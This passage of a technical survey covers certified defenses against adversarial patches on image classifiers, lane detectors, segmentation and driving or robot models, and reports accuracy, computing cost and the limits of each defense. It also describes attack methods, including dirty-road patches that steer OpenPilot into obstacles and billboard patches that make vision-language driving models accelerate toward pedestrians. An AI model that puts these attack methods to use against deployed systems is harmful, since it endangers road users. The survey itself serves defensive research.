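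In simulated attacks on ImageNet with a vision transformer, the average estimated patch size was 51 pixels for a 30-pixel patch and 141 pixels for a 110-pixel patch. Using the estimate instead of the true size reduced PatchCleanser's certified accuracy from 57.9% to 53.3% for the smaller patch and from 22.0% to 9.6% for the larger one. On CIFAR-10, where the images are as small as many sign crops, the estimate for a 3-pixel patch was 9 pixels after rounding up. Using that estimate with a ResNet-50 reduced certified accuracy from 20.6% to 0.8%.

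IBCD depends on the strong assumption that a patch misleads the classifier whenever even one of its pixels shows. Yang and colleagues chose this assumption to represent the strongest possible attack, and their simulated patches satisfy it, but it also makes patch size easier to measure. A real sticker may stop working when only a sliver of it shows. Masks slightly smaller than the sticker would then still give a stable label, so IBCD would keep shrinking them and underestimate the sticker's size. An attacker could design a sticker to cause this error.

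IBCD also needs its own size limit, so Yang and colleagues assume that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image, which ensures that the first masks hide it. They justify the limit by noting that many objects are smaller than a quarter of the image and could disappear under a larger patch. They add that column voting can't certify patches wider than half the image, and that PatchCleanser certifies only about a fifth of ImageNet photographs at that size.

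This limit removes much of the benefit. IBCD takes the correct label from its first round, so its guarantee requires the classifier to be right under any two of the largest masks. An image that meets this condition already has a PatchCleanser certificate for every patch within the quarter-image limit, and the estimate adds nothing to that certificate. For other images, both the first label and the estimate may be wrong.

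### Where the sticker's influence ends

All these proofs compare two images that are identical outside the patch. But when a camera photographs a sticker on a sign, blur from the lens or the car's motion mixes light from the sticker into neighboring pixels, so the changed area is larger than the sticker.

A fixed amount of blur increases a sticker's share of the crop most on distant signs. If blur spreads the sticker's influence by one pixel on each side, the 15 cm sticker in the earlier table grows from 15 to 17 pixels wide at 10 m, and its share rises from 4% to 5.1%. At 30 m, it grows from 5 to 7 pixels, and its share rises from 4% to 7.8%.

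Processing inside the camera can spread a patch's influence further. Most color sensors record only one color at each pixel, and the camera calculates the other two from neighboring pixels. Noise reduction and sharpening also combine neighboring pixels. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a change to one pixel can alter the whole block. Automatic exposure can change the brightness of the entire frame. A sticker covering 0.011% of the frame would barely affect the exposure, but a proof that requires pixels outside the patch to be identical would need an additional guarantee to cover even faint changes across the frame.

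Resizing can also make a patch larger than the certificate covers. Xiang and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels with bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from a 4 by 4 group of old ones. A 5-pixel patch in the original becomes 35 pixels wide, but the interpolation can spread its influence over about 55 pixels. A certificate for a 35-pixel square therefore covers a patch added to the enlarged image, but not a 5-pixel patch added before resizing. Masking the small image first and then enlarging each masked copy solves this, because a mask that covers the patch removes it before interpolation can spread it.

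Shrinking a large crop raises the same problem. If the camera's 75-pixel sign becomes a 32-pixel image, the 15-pixel sticker should be about 6.4 pixels wide, but bicubic shrinking with the usual smoothing can spread the sticker's influence over 10 pixels. Here too, the defense can mask the crop before resizing it. It can't do this for blur or for processing already done inside the camera.

A defense can cause this problem itself, as with the filter in *Filtered-ViT*. Its windows are up to 7 pixels wide, so a patch can affect pixels up to 3 pixels beyond its edge before the voting starts. The formula for the required lead does not account for this spread. The filter can also use a map of the network's attention to each pixel. If the network computes that map from the whole patched image, the patch could influence the filtering anywhere, and counting the strips it overlaps would not prove robustness.

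A defender can include a safety margin in the patch size. Suppose the crop is n pixels wide and shows an area W cm wide, the largest expected sticker is S cm wide, and its influence spreads by up to b pixels on each side. The defense should then allow for a patch of

p = nS/W (rounded up) + 1 + 2b pixels.

The extra pixel is needed because the sticker's edges rarely line up with the pixel grid. For a 15 cm sticker on a 75 cm sign in a 32-pixel crop, with b = 1, this gives 7 + 1 + 2 = 10 pixels. With up to six masks along each edge, each mask is then 13 pixels wide, and two can hide a third of the image. In the test by Saxena and colleagues, which allowed for 5-pixel patches, two masks could hide only 16% of the image.

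To choose b, the defender could photograph the same sign with and without very dark and very bright stickers, at different distances and speeds and in different light, and measure how far the changes extend. The certificate would then be valid only if the camera never spreads a sticker's influence further than it did in those measurements.

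## Accuracy and computing costs

A model defended against even one small square sticker may misread images that nobody has attacked, may fail to certify images that it reads correctly, and takes longer to run than the undefended model. These drawbacks are greater when the defense must cover larger stickers.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reduces accuracy only slightly but takes much more computing time. Xiang and colleagues tested it with a vision transformer that labels 84.8% of the photographs correctly without a defense and 83.9% with PatchCleanser. Only 62.1% of the photographs are certified against patches covering 2% of the image, so the defended model labels another 22% correctly without any guarantee. PatchCleanser increases the time per photograph from 17 to 672 milliseconds.

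### Results on ImageNet

The table compares recovery defenses against a patch that is 32 pixels wide and covers about 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The defenses in the first two rows are only of historical interest.

| Defense | Network | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing (2020, history) | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
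| PatchGuard (2020, history) | BagNet | not compared | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Smoothed vision transformer | Vision transformer | 81.8% | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| PatchCleanser, original test | Vision transformer | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser, less training data | Vision transformer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| PatchCURE, fast setting | Vision transformer | 83.7% | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| PatchCURE, accurate setting | Vision transformer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 61.6% |
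| CertMask | Vision transformer | 84.8% | 84.5% | 75.5% (no recovery proof) |

In the original results, derandomized smoothing lowered clean accuracy by more than 30 percentage points and certified one photograph in seven. Salman and colleagues did somewhat better with the same type of network by choosing more carefully when to stop training, reaching 51.5% clean and 18.3% certified accuracy. To separate the effect of the transformer from that of size, they also compared two large networks of similar size. With strips 19 pixels wide, the convolutional network certified 28.1% of the photographs and the transformer certified 38.3%.

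The transformers in the table share an architecture but differ in training. The one in the original PatchCleanser test was pretrained on a larger image collection. In their PatchCURE tests, Xiang and colleagues used a transformer without this pretraining, and PatchCleanser's figures fell to 82.5% and 61.1%, which are the fair ones to compare with PatchCURE's. Salman and colleagues started from a transformer about two points weaker still, but that difference is far too small to explain why their defense's certified accuracy is 23 points lower.

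PatchCURE's accurate setting does about as well as PatchCleanser because it is nearly the same defense, with the masks applied before the first attention layer. The fast setting applies them after the last layer. Its clean accuracy is 5.4 percentage points lower than the accurate setting's, and the share of photographs it certifies is 17 points lower.

CertMask's 75.5% does not belong in the same ranking because the method has no proof of recovery. Lyu and colleagues probably counted photographs that pass the weaker one-mask test. Xiang and colleagues' result for a one-mask detector supports this reading, since it certified 74.3% with the same type of transformer and the same patch size.

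### How much of the gap is real

A photograph without a certificate may still be safe, and such photographs could in principle account for most of the gap between clean and certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues checked this by attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches designed to fool the undefended transformer. After 100 rounds of optimization at one random position, PatchCleanser still labeled 77.2% of them correctly. When the attack ran for 200 rounds and tried ten positions, the figure fell to 69.9%, compared with the 63.6% that PatchCleanser had certified.

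Accuracy against the best possible patches therefore lies between 63.6% and 69.9% on this sample. If clean accuracy was close to the usual 84%, real weakness to patches accounts for at least two-thirds of the gap between clean accuracy and the 63.6% lower bound, and an attack designed for PatchCleanser might have exposed more. The undefended transformer got 1.7% right under the weaker attack and none under the stronger one.

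Most of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from the classifier's mistakes on masked images. Some are unavoidable because the masks hide the whole object. Others happen even though a person could still recognize the object from the part left visible, and better training can correct those.

### Training on masked images

PatchCleanser's usual training includes Cutout, which blacks out two squares at random positions in each training image, each 128 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. On ImageNet, this raised the transformer's certified accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1%. The gain was much larger on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a collection of small photographs each centered on one digit. There, Cutout raised a ResNet's certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4% of the image from 0.9% to 65.3%, without reducing clean accuracy.

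Random squares often land where they do little harm, so the network gets less practice with the masks that cause errors. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Greedy Cutout, a method that searches for the harmful masks. It tries each of the defense's masks on a training image and keeps the one that raises the network's loss most. The loss grows as the network becomes less confident in the right label. With that mask in place, the method picks a second the same way, and the network then trains on the image with both masks.

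With 36 masks, this search takes 36 + 35 = 71 predictions per image, compared with 666 for checking every combination. Saha and colleagues reduced the number to 26. To choose each of the two masks, they first try nine large masks and then only the four small masks that lie over the worst large one. This shortcut loses little accuracy on SVHN with a ResNet, where the 26-prediction search led to 67.5% certified accuracy, the 71-prediction search to 69.5% and the exhaustive search to 69.3%.

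The gains over ordinary Cutout were modest on everyday photographs and larger on digits. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 61.2% to 63.1% against 2% patches and from 58.1% to 62.3% against 3% patches. Clean accuracy fell by about one point in both cases. On SVHN digits, certified accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.8%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

### Road signs

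A few strokes determine the label of a speed limit sign, as they do for a house number. In the November 2026 study cited earlier, Saxena and colleagues measured how this affects PatchCleanser. They tested it on 2,000 GTSRB images with a square patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. One classifier was a small five-layer network trained from scratch on 32-pixel images. The other was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which took 128-pixel images with patches 20 pixels wide.

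They trained each network twice. Normal training used unmasked signs with varied brightness. In what they call mask-aware training, every image had two masks from PatchCleanser's own set of 36. They drew one mask at random from the full set. For the other, they drew from the 16 masks nearest the center half the time and from the full set otherwise, so about 85% of the training images had at least one of those 16 masks. The defense and its certification test stayed the same, so the proof still holds.

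| Network and training | Clean, no defense | Clean, defended | Certified | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

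With normal training, PatchCleanser certified almost no signs and even reduced accuracy under attack. Masks over the center caused this by hiding the digits that distinguish 30 from 80. Mask-aware training raised the number of certified signs from 34 to 1,070 for the small network and from 96 to 1,200 for the ResNet-50.

Saxena and colleagues report that the new training lowered the defended model's clean accuracy by only 0.6 and 2.4 points compared with the same defense around a normally trained network. A carmaker deciding whether to install a defense would compare it with no defense. On that comparison, the ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.7%, and it misreads 126 of 2,000 clean signs instead of 16. PatchCleanser's loss on ImageNet was less than one point.

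Whether the defense is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often signs carry patches. Against the patches in this test, the defended ResNet-50 classifies more signs correctly overall than the undefended one only if more than about 38% of them are attacked. If the best possible patches fooled the undefended network every time and reduced the defended one's accuracy to its certified 60%, the break-even point would be about 8%. This calculation counts all errors equally, although missing a stop sign matters more than misreading a parking sign.

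The results under attack are also rather optimistic, because the patches targeted the undefended network and each had only 100 optimization steps at one random position. All the patches were digital, so the test did not include printing, blur or changing light. Each version had only one training run. With 2,000 test images, sampling error could shift the 60.0% by about two points either way, but a second training run might differ by more.

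### A fairer baseline

Some of the 55-point gain comes from the choice of comparison. Saxena and colleagues call the version trained without Cutout the original PatchCleanser, but they note that PatchCleanser normally includes Cutout training. They did not test ordinary Cutout on GTSRB. On house numbers, it raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from almost zero to 65.3%, so it might well have produced much of the improvement on signs.

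In their Greedy Cutout experiments, Saha and colleagues also trained on random pairs of the defense's own masks. With a ResNet on SVHN, pairs from the 36-mask set gave 50.4% certified accuracy, and adding pairs of larger masks raised this to 56.7%. Ordinary Cutout reached 55.5%. Training on the exact masks the defense will use therefore seems to have no special benefit.

The bias toward the center might still help on signs, where the decisive symbol is nearly always in the same place. But a similar idea did not help on digits. When Saha and colleagues masked the region that most influenced the network's answer, certified accuracy was 55.8%, about the same as with random masks. Searching for the masks that caused the largest errors worked much better. An obvious next experiment would be to compare sign classifiers trained with ordinary Cutout, central masks and Greedy Cutout.

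### Reading a sign without its center

Saxena and colleagues describe the bias toward central masks as "forcing reliance on peripheral cues", but do not identify the cues. Some are legitimate. A stop sign is still an octagon when a mask hides part of the word, and a warning sign is still a triangle. Parts of a digit may also remain visible around the masks. The SVHN results suggest that networks can use these parts, since a house number has no distinctive frame to identify it. But the digits on a speed limit sign take up less of the image, so a pair of masks can hide more of them.

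Other cues would be accidents of the dataset. For example, 30 km/h signs may appear mostly in front of buildings and 80 km/h signs mostly in front of trees. Training a network to label thousands of signs with hidden digits strongly favors learning such patterns. They would improve its score on test photographs from the same roads but could cause errors elsewhere.

The earlier "30" and "80" photographs become identical once two masks hide the first digit. If a classifier is still certified on many real photographs of both signs, even though some pair of masks fully hides the decisive digit in each, it must be using some other difference between the photographs, such as the lettering's position, the background or the lighting.

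The certificate remains valid in such a case, because the proof doesn't depend on which cues the classifier uses. But certified accuracy is supposed to predict performance on new photographs, and it won't if the accidental cue is missing or misleading. On a 30 km/h road through a forest, the network might misread even an untouched sign once a mask hides the digits.

The overall figures do not show how much the defense relies on such cues. Speed limit signs make up 651 of the 2,000 test images, and Saxena and colleagues do not report how many of them gained certificates. The ResNet-50's 1,200 certificates could all belong to the other 1,349 signs. The researchers' map of errors under single masks suggests that the small network improved on speed limit signs, because the central failures largely disappear, but a certificate requires success under every pair of masks, which is harder.

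Researchers could count certificates for each type of sign, or black out the whole sign and check whether the network can still predict the speed limit from the background. They could also edit a certified "30" photograph so that it shows "80". If a pair of masks hides the edited area, the masked photograph is the same as before the edit. The classifier must then still output "30" under that pair, so PatchCleanser could not certify the edited sign as "80".

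### Time per image

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms between frames. The table compares this with the time each defense took to process one ImageNet photograph. Xiang and colleagues measured the first four times on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics card for the PatchCleanser paper, and the others on a newer RTX A4000 for the PatchCURE paper. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during the processing time.

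| Defense | Graphics card | Time | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | RTX 2080 Ti | 17 ms | 0.2 m |
| Derandomized smoothing | RTX 2080 Ti | 4,740 ms | 66 m |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | RTX 2080 Ti | 672 ms | 9.3 m |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | RTX 2080 Ti | 79 ms | 1.1 m |
| None (vision transformer) | RTX A4000 | 7.5 ms | 0.1 m |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | RTX A4000 | 461 ms | 6.4 m |
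| PatchCURE, masks after layer 6 | RTX A4000 | 32 ms | 0.5 m |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 12 | RTX A4000 | 10 ms | 0.1 m |

With four masks instead of 36, PatchCleanser is more than eight times as fast and loses only about one percentage point of clean accuracy. But each mask is much larger, and certified accuracy falls from 62.2% to 44.3% on the 5,000 photographs in this comparison. Even with four masks, processing an image takes more than two frame intervals.

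Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defense on only some of the frames. At 672 ms per frame, it could handle about one frame in 20. A car traveling at 50 km/h that first detects a sign from 30 m away reaches it in 2.2 seconds, which is enough time for three readings with this defense but not for one with early smoothing. Several graphics cards could also share the work, because the classifier can process each masked copy separately.

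These times are averages for clean photographs, and an attack makes PatchCleanser slower. In the earlier stop-sign example, disagreement between the masked copies raised the number of predictions from 36 to 105, which takes about 1.8 seconds at 17 ms each. The maximum of 666 predictions would take about 11 seconds, so an attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer might still delay the correct answer until the car has passed the sign. The challenger masking variant makes at most 71 predictions, which would take about 1.2 seconds.

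PatchCURE largely solves the speed problem on a workstation, because it runs part of the network only once. With the masks after the sixth of 12 attention layers, it finishes just within the time between two frames and reaches 81.8% clean and 47.5% certified accuracy. More computing time alone doesn't raise certified accuracy much. In this version, tiles in the early layers exchange information within groups two columns wide, so a 32-pixel patch can corrupt four of the 14 columns. When Xiang and colleagues moved the masks to the start and kept them equally wide, certified accuracy rose only to 47.8%. Certified accuracy above 60% required smaller masks and 433 ms.

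The fast version also does much worse on digits. With the masks after the sixth layer, PatchCURE certified 33.8% of SVHN house-number images against a 2% patch, whereas PatchCleanser with a transformer certified 71.7% against a slightly larger patch. The two transformers were trained differently, but that made little difference on ImageNet. Nobody has published PatchCURE results for GTSRB, but the SVHN results suggest that the fast version would lose more certificates on speed limit signs than on everyday photographs.

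Lyu and colleagues give no running times for CertMask. The undefended transformer in the PatchCURE tests processed about 192 images per second, so CertMask's 1,176 masked copies would take roughly six seconds.

Times from different tests can be misleading. Salman and colleagues processed 1,024 photographs in 58.7 seconds, or 57 ms each, with the most accurate version of their smoothed transformer. In the PatchCURE tests, the same defense processed only 0.8 photographs per second, about 20 times slower. Xiang and colleagues found that larger batches barely helped, so the difference probably came from the hardware or the code rather than the batch size.

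A car's computer has to run the detector and other driving software alongside the defense, and one frame may contain several signs. PatchCleanser with 36 masks used 2.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, about six times as much as the undefended transformer, while the fastest PatchCURE settings needed almost no extra memory. Xiang and colleagues consider their workstation tests closer to cloud computing than to a vehicle, and leave a version for small onboard computers to future work. Sign classifiers can be much smaller than an ImageNet transformer, which should help, but Saxena and colleagues did not publish running times for theirs.

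## Lanes and whole driving scenes

A certificate for a sign classifier covers only what happens after a detector has found the sign and cropped it from the frame. The classifier outputs a single label, but much of what a car needs from its camera takes another form, such as a curve along the edge of the lane, a label for every pixel, a list of nearby people and vehicles, or a steering angle.

PatchCleanser's proof requires predictions to agree exactly across masks. A classifier can output "stop" under every mask, but a detected lane line shifts slightly whenever a mask hides part of the road, so a defense for lane detection needs a tolerance for small differences. The proof also requires that the correct answer be recoverable from the rest of the image, which may not be possible in a street scene if the patch covers a distant pedestrian or several meters of lane marking.

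The right tolerance for lanes is hard to choose. The standard score counts a detected point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line. But Sato and Chen (2021) point out in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* that a car can stay centered despite larger errors if the detected lines run parallel to the real ones, and that errors close to the car matter more than distant ones. They attacked four types of lane detector with road patches and painted lines. The detector that held up best on the standard scores did worst when they connected it to steering software. A certificate for the standard score might therefore not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

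### Dirty road patches

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked automated lane centering, which steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. They targeted OpenPilot, open-source software that owners can add to more than 80 car models. OpenPilot finds the lane lines in the camera image, plans a path midway between them and steers along it.

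The attack uses a printed adhesive sheet that looks like a dirty asphalt repair. Attackers could lay it while posing as road workers. The pattern is gray and darker than the lane markings. If the sheet covers a marking, the attackers print the same marking on top, so human drivers still see the lane in the right place.

Because the car limits how fast the steering can turn, even an extreme error in one frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph. The patch therefore has to work for many frames in a row, and what the camera sees in each frame depends on how far the earlier ones have turned the car.

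Sato and colleagues simulated the car's movement while they designed the patch. They took an ordinary recording of the road, converted each frame to a view from above and inserted the patch. They then shifted and rotated the view to match the car's new position and converted it back. Gradient descent adjusted the pattern to bend the planned path to one side over the whole sequence.

They tested the attack on 40 ten-second recordings, steering the car once to the left and once to the right, with patches 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 cases and two stronger ones in all of them, after about 0.9 seconds on average. A shorter patch, 12 m long, succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the best straight white line painted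 in the same area.

The patches in those tests were digital. For a physical test, the team printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at them. The software steered 0.9° to the right without the patch and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the 23.4° the team had predicted. The attack also worked under 12 light levels, from sunset to an overcast midday.

In a driving simulator, a 70 m patch made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions. On a real road, a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot at about 28 mph hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. Its automatic emergency braking never came on, and its collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

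On that road, however, the team replaced the lane detector's output with the effect of a simulated attack instead of using a real patch. They never drove a full-size car over a full-size patch, and they could not test other companies' systems, such as Tesla's.

### Why the road patch escapes a certificate

The dirty road patch is far larger than the stickers that certificates usually cover. Suppose the camera from the earlier sign example is 1.2 m above the road and points straight ahead. A patch 5.4 m wide and 36 m long, starting 7 m away, covers about 3% of the frame, but the smallest square containing it covers 29%. When the near end reaches the bottom of the frame, 2.2 m from the camera, the patch covers about 30% of the frame and spans its full width. Every vertical strip in a voting defense would then contain part of the patch.

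Masking the patch would also hide the lane lines that the system needs to detect, because a standard highway lane is 3.6 m wide and a mask that covers the patch covers both lines along the patch's full length. The attack also works when the patch is split up, and a version made of eight smaller pieces succeeded in up to 93.8% of cases.

Many lane detectors, including OpenPilot's, carry information over from earlier frames. A mask on the current frame does not remove the patch's effect on this stored information, so the masked prediction may still differ from the one on a clean road. The defense would have to mask every frame that contributed to the stored information. The attack also changes the car's position, so later frames differ from those in a clean recording, and certificates for the clean recording do not cover them.

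Some attacks on lane detectors put nothing on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes shaped objects on private land that cast shadows with bright gaps, which lane detectors mistake for markings. In simulation, the attack caused lane violations in up to 100% of runs. It also made a real car using a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, leave its lane. A patch certificate covers any color change inside the patch, so it could in principle cover a shadow, but only if the whole pattern fit within the size limit.

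### Lane defenses without proofs

No one appears to have published a certified patch defense for lane detection. Sato and colleagues tested five general-purpose defenses that alter the image before the model processes it, including JPEG compression and blurring. With the defenses set so that they did not disturb normal driving, the patch attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

Defenses built for lanes do better. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) adds a small network that checks whether each detected line looks like a lane line. The network caught 98% of patch attacks and accepted at least 95% of true lanes, while adding 10% to the running time. It caught 90% of bounded attacks designed to get past the check.

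In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to limit the effect of the detector's errors on the car rather than correct them. They observed that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines drops sharply near a dirty patch. When it drops, their system switches to a second network that estimates how uncertain each line is, and then plans a more cautious path. This reduced the car's sideways deviation by 55% to 90%. An attacker might prevent the switch by designing a patch that keeps the confidence high.

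The closest certified work on geometric outputs deals with keypoints, such as the position of an airplane's nose in a photograph. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) starts from the error that the whole system can tolerate and derives an error limit for each keypoint. Lane detection could use the same approach, starting from the 0.735 m that a centered car can drift before it reaches the edge of a highway lane.

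The threat model is much narrower, though. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) uses a set of 40 disturbances, such as people and vehicles at an airport, and certifies against every blend of up to four disturbed images. The certificate generally doesn't cover a pattern that an attacker chooses freely, because such a pattern is generally not one of these blends.

### A guarantee for each pixel

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel as, for example, road, building or sky. Yatsura and colleagues developed a certified defense for it called demasked smoothing. Because a segmentation model must also label the pixels under a mask, the defense first fills the masked areas using an inpainting network, which predicts the missing parts of a picture. An ordinary segmentation model then labels the completed picture. Poor inpainting can reduce accuracy but cannot invalidate the proof, because the inpainting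 network receives nothing from the masked area.

For certified recovery, the defense divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and the inpainting network fills in the other four-fifths of each copy. A patch can touch at most two neighboring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If a pixel is labeled "road" in all five copies, it keeps that label in at least three after any attack, so the majority label stays the same.

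Certified detection applies the one-mask test for classifiers to each pixel, with masks that each hide one column. The defense raises an alert for each pixel whose label in the original image differs from its label in any completed copy.

The table shows results on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 150 classes. Mean overlap is the area shared by a class's predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. Certified recall is the share of a class's true pixels with a correct, certified label.

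| Guarantee | Patch share of image | Mean overlap, clean images | Pixels correct and certified | Certified recall, large classes | Certified recall, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1% | 53.1% | 63.6% | 57.3% | 32.6% |
| Recovery | 0.5% | 24.9% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 13.0% |

Detection leaves the model's output unchanged but raises false alerts for about 20% of correctly labeled pixels. Recovery cuts the mean overlap by more than half, even with a smaller patch, because four-fifths of every image copy is guessed.

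The share of certified pixels also overstates protection for driving, because large areas such as road and sky contribute most of the pixels. Averaged over all classes, recovery certifies only 13% of a class's pixels. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since even a 0.5% patch can cover a whole road sign 10 m away.

The defense is also slow. Certifying recovery for 2,000 images took about 1.2 hours on five graphics processors, or roughly 11 seconds of processor time per image. Yatsura and colleagues tested it only on general image collections, not on driving footage.

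For lists of objects, two earlier defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, certify that a patch cannot hide an object from a detector.

### A yes-or-no question for each label

*PatchDEMUX* deals with a simpler description of a scene, a list of the types of object in it. It treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a person?", and applies PatchCleanser to each one. Each run of the classifier covers all the labels, so the same masked copies can be used for every label and the amount of computation stays close to PatchCleanser's.

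The certificate sets an upper limit on the number of mistakes. No patch can remove a label that is present and certified. The method assumes that every uncertified label is a mistake, either missed if it is present or falsely reported if it is absent. This gives guaranteed minimum values for recall (the share of present labels that the system reports) and precision (the share of reported labels that are correct).

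A second calculation improves these limits by using the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a street photograph contains a person, a bicycle and a traffic light, and none of their labels has a certificate. If patches near the bottom of the image could remove only the first two labels, and patches near the top could remove only the third, one patch can remove at most two labels, so the guaranteed recall is one-third instead of zero.

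On MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 object types, the undefended classifier had an average precision of 91.1%. This score combines precision over all levels of recall. The defense lowered the score to 85.3% on clean images and guaranteed 44.9% against patches covering 2% of the image, or 41.8% without the location calculation. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object types, the defended classifier scored 92.6% on clean images and had a guaranteed score of 56.0%.

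These guarantees cover whether an object is in the image, not where it is or how many there are. A certified "person" could be on the sidewalk or in front of the car, so the car would still need another system, with its own protection, to decide whether to brake.

### Patches against models that drive

Some newer systems go from camera images to a driving decision in a single model. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models that combine vision with language, using the CARLA driving simulator. They put their patches where advertisements normally hang. They designed a bus shelter poster to make the model accelerate toward a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and a billboard to make it steer into a highway barrier.

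With a patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The errors lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, or roughly three to four seconds, so averaging over a few frames would not have removed them. The attackers needed about 6,000 queries for each patch and no knowledge of the models' internals.

A patch can fool a driving model without changing where the car goes. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Patches that made a car stop often worked across systems, but steering attacks also had to get past software downstream of the model. If the model's path points too far from the next GPS target, two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, discard the path and steer toward the target instead.

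Such rules offer limited protection. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also attacked TCP, among other systems. The attacker's car drives in front of the victim and displays patterns on a rear screen. A rear camera shows how the victim responds, and software picks the next pattern from a prepared set. The victim keeps obeying traffic rules while it gradually leaves its route. In simulation, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes.

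Unlike the dirty road patch, these posters and screens can fit within the usual size limits. At 10 m from the crosswalk, the bus-shelter poster takes up 5% to 7% of the frame's width, or under 1% of the frame's area if it appears roughly square. A screen 1.5 m square on a car 8 m ahead would cover about 1.7% of the frame in the earlier camera model. A mask could hide either one and leave most of the scene visible. Masking proofs hold for any pattern, so they still apply when the screen changes. The main obstacle is that the output is an action, so predictions under different masks rarely match exactly.

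Some planners choose from a fixed list of paths, which turns driving into a classification problem with thousands of labels. Certification would still often fail, because many paths on such a list are nearly identical and masks would switch the choice from one to its neighbor. Attacks on the final choice also caused collisions in 26% to 51% of test scenarios in *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026), although they used faint changes to the whole front-camera image, not patches.

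### Certified actions for a robot arm

In August 2026, Lu, Peng and colleagues published *CertVLA*, a certified defense for robots that turn camera images and natural-language instructions into movements. It adapts double masking by requiring outputs to agree within a tolerance instead of exactly.

Let A_i be the action that the model predicts with mask i in place, and A_ij the action with masks i and j together. The defense looks for a mask i such that

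d(A_ij, A_i) ≤ τ × Q_ij for every second mask j.

The function d measures how far apart two actions are, and Q_ij is the disagreement that masks i and j normally cause on clean images. The tolerance τ is the same for all pairs. If some mask i passes, the robot carries out A_i. As in PatchCleanser, one of the second masks hides the patch, so the robot's action is within the tolerance of a prediction that the attacker could not influence. A whole run is certified if this holds every time the robot queries the model.

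The certificate alone does not guarantee that the robot completes its task, because the prediction with the patch hidden may also be wrong. The guarantee also requires that the robot reach the goal in every run where its actions stay this close to such predictions.

Only the choice of τ is statistical. The team set it so that a new run without an attack has at least a 50% chance of passing at every step, provided it resembles the calibration runs. Once a run has a certificate, the argument about the hidden patch holds with certainty, so the 50% is not a confidence level for the protection. Raising the 50% would require a larger τ, which would make the guarantee looser.

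In simulated patch attacks on four models, the defended robots completed 84% to 94% of tasks on average, and 62% to 94% with a certificate. In ten trials with a real arm, the robot succeeded nine times without a patch, four with a patch, and six with a patch and the defense. Three of those six runs had a certificate. As with MRCert's results on attacked photographs, these rates are not guaranteed minimums, because a different patch could leave more runs without a certificate.

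Lu and colleagues did not test CertVLA on driving, and no comparable certified defense for driving models appears to have been published. Such a defense would need a very small tolerance. At 65 mph, a constant error of only 0.04° in the front-wheel angle makes a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase drift 0.735 m in 2.5 seconds if nothing corrects it. Predictions with the patch hidden would normally steer the car back toward the center, but under the certificate, the attacker can still push the other way at every step. A proof for driving would have to show that the corrections keep the car in its lane.

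## Realistic attackers and the safety argument

A certificate concerns one image and one model. To conclude that it makes a car safer, a carmaker also has to assume that:

1. the attacker uses only a patch within the stated limits
2. the rest of the image stays the same
3. the detector has found the sign and cropped it correctly
4. the rates measured on test photographs hold on the road
5. a wrong label would lead to harm that the right label prevents.

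The proofs cover none of these assumptions, and all five are open to objections.

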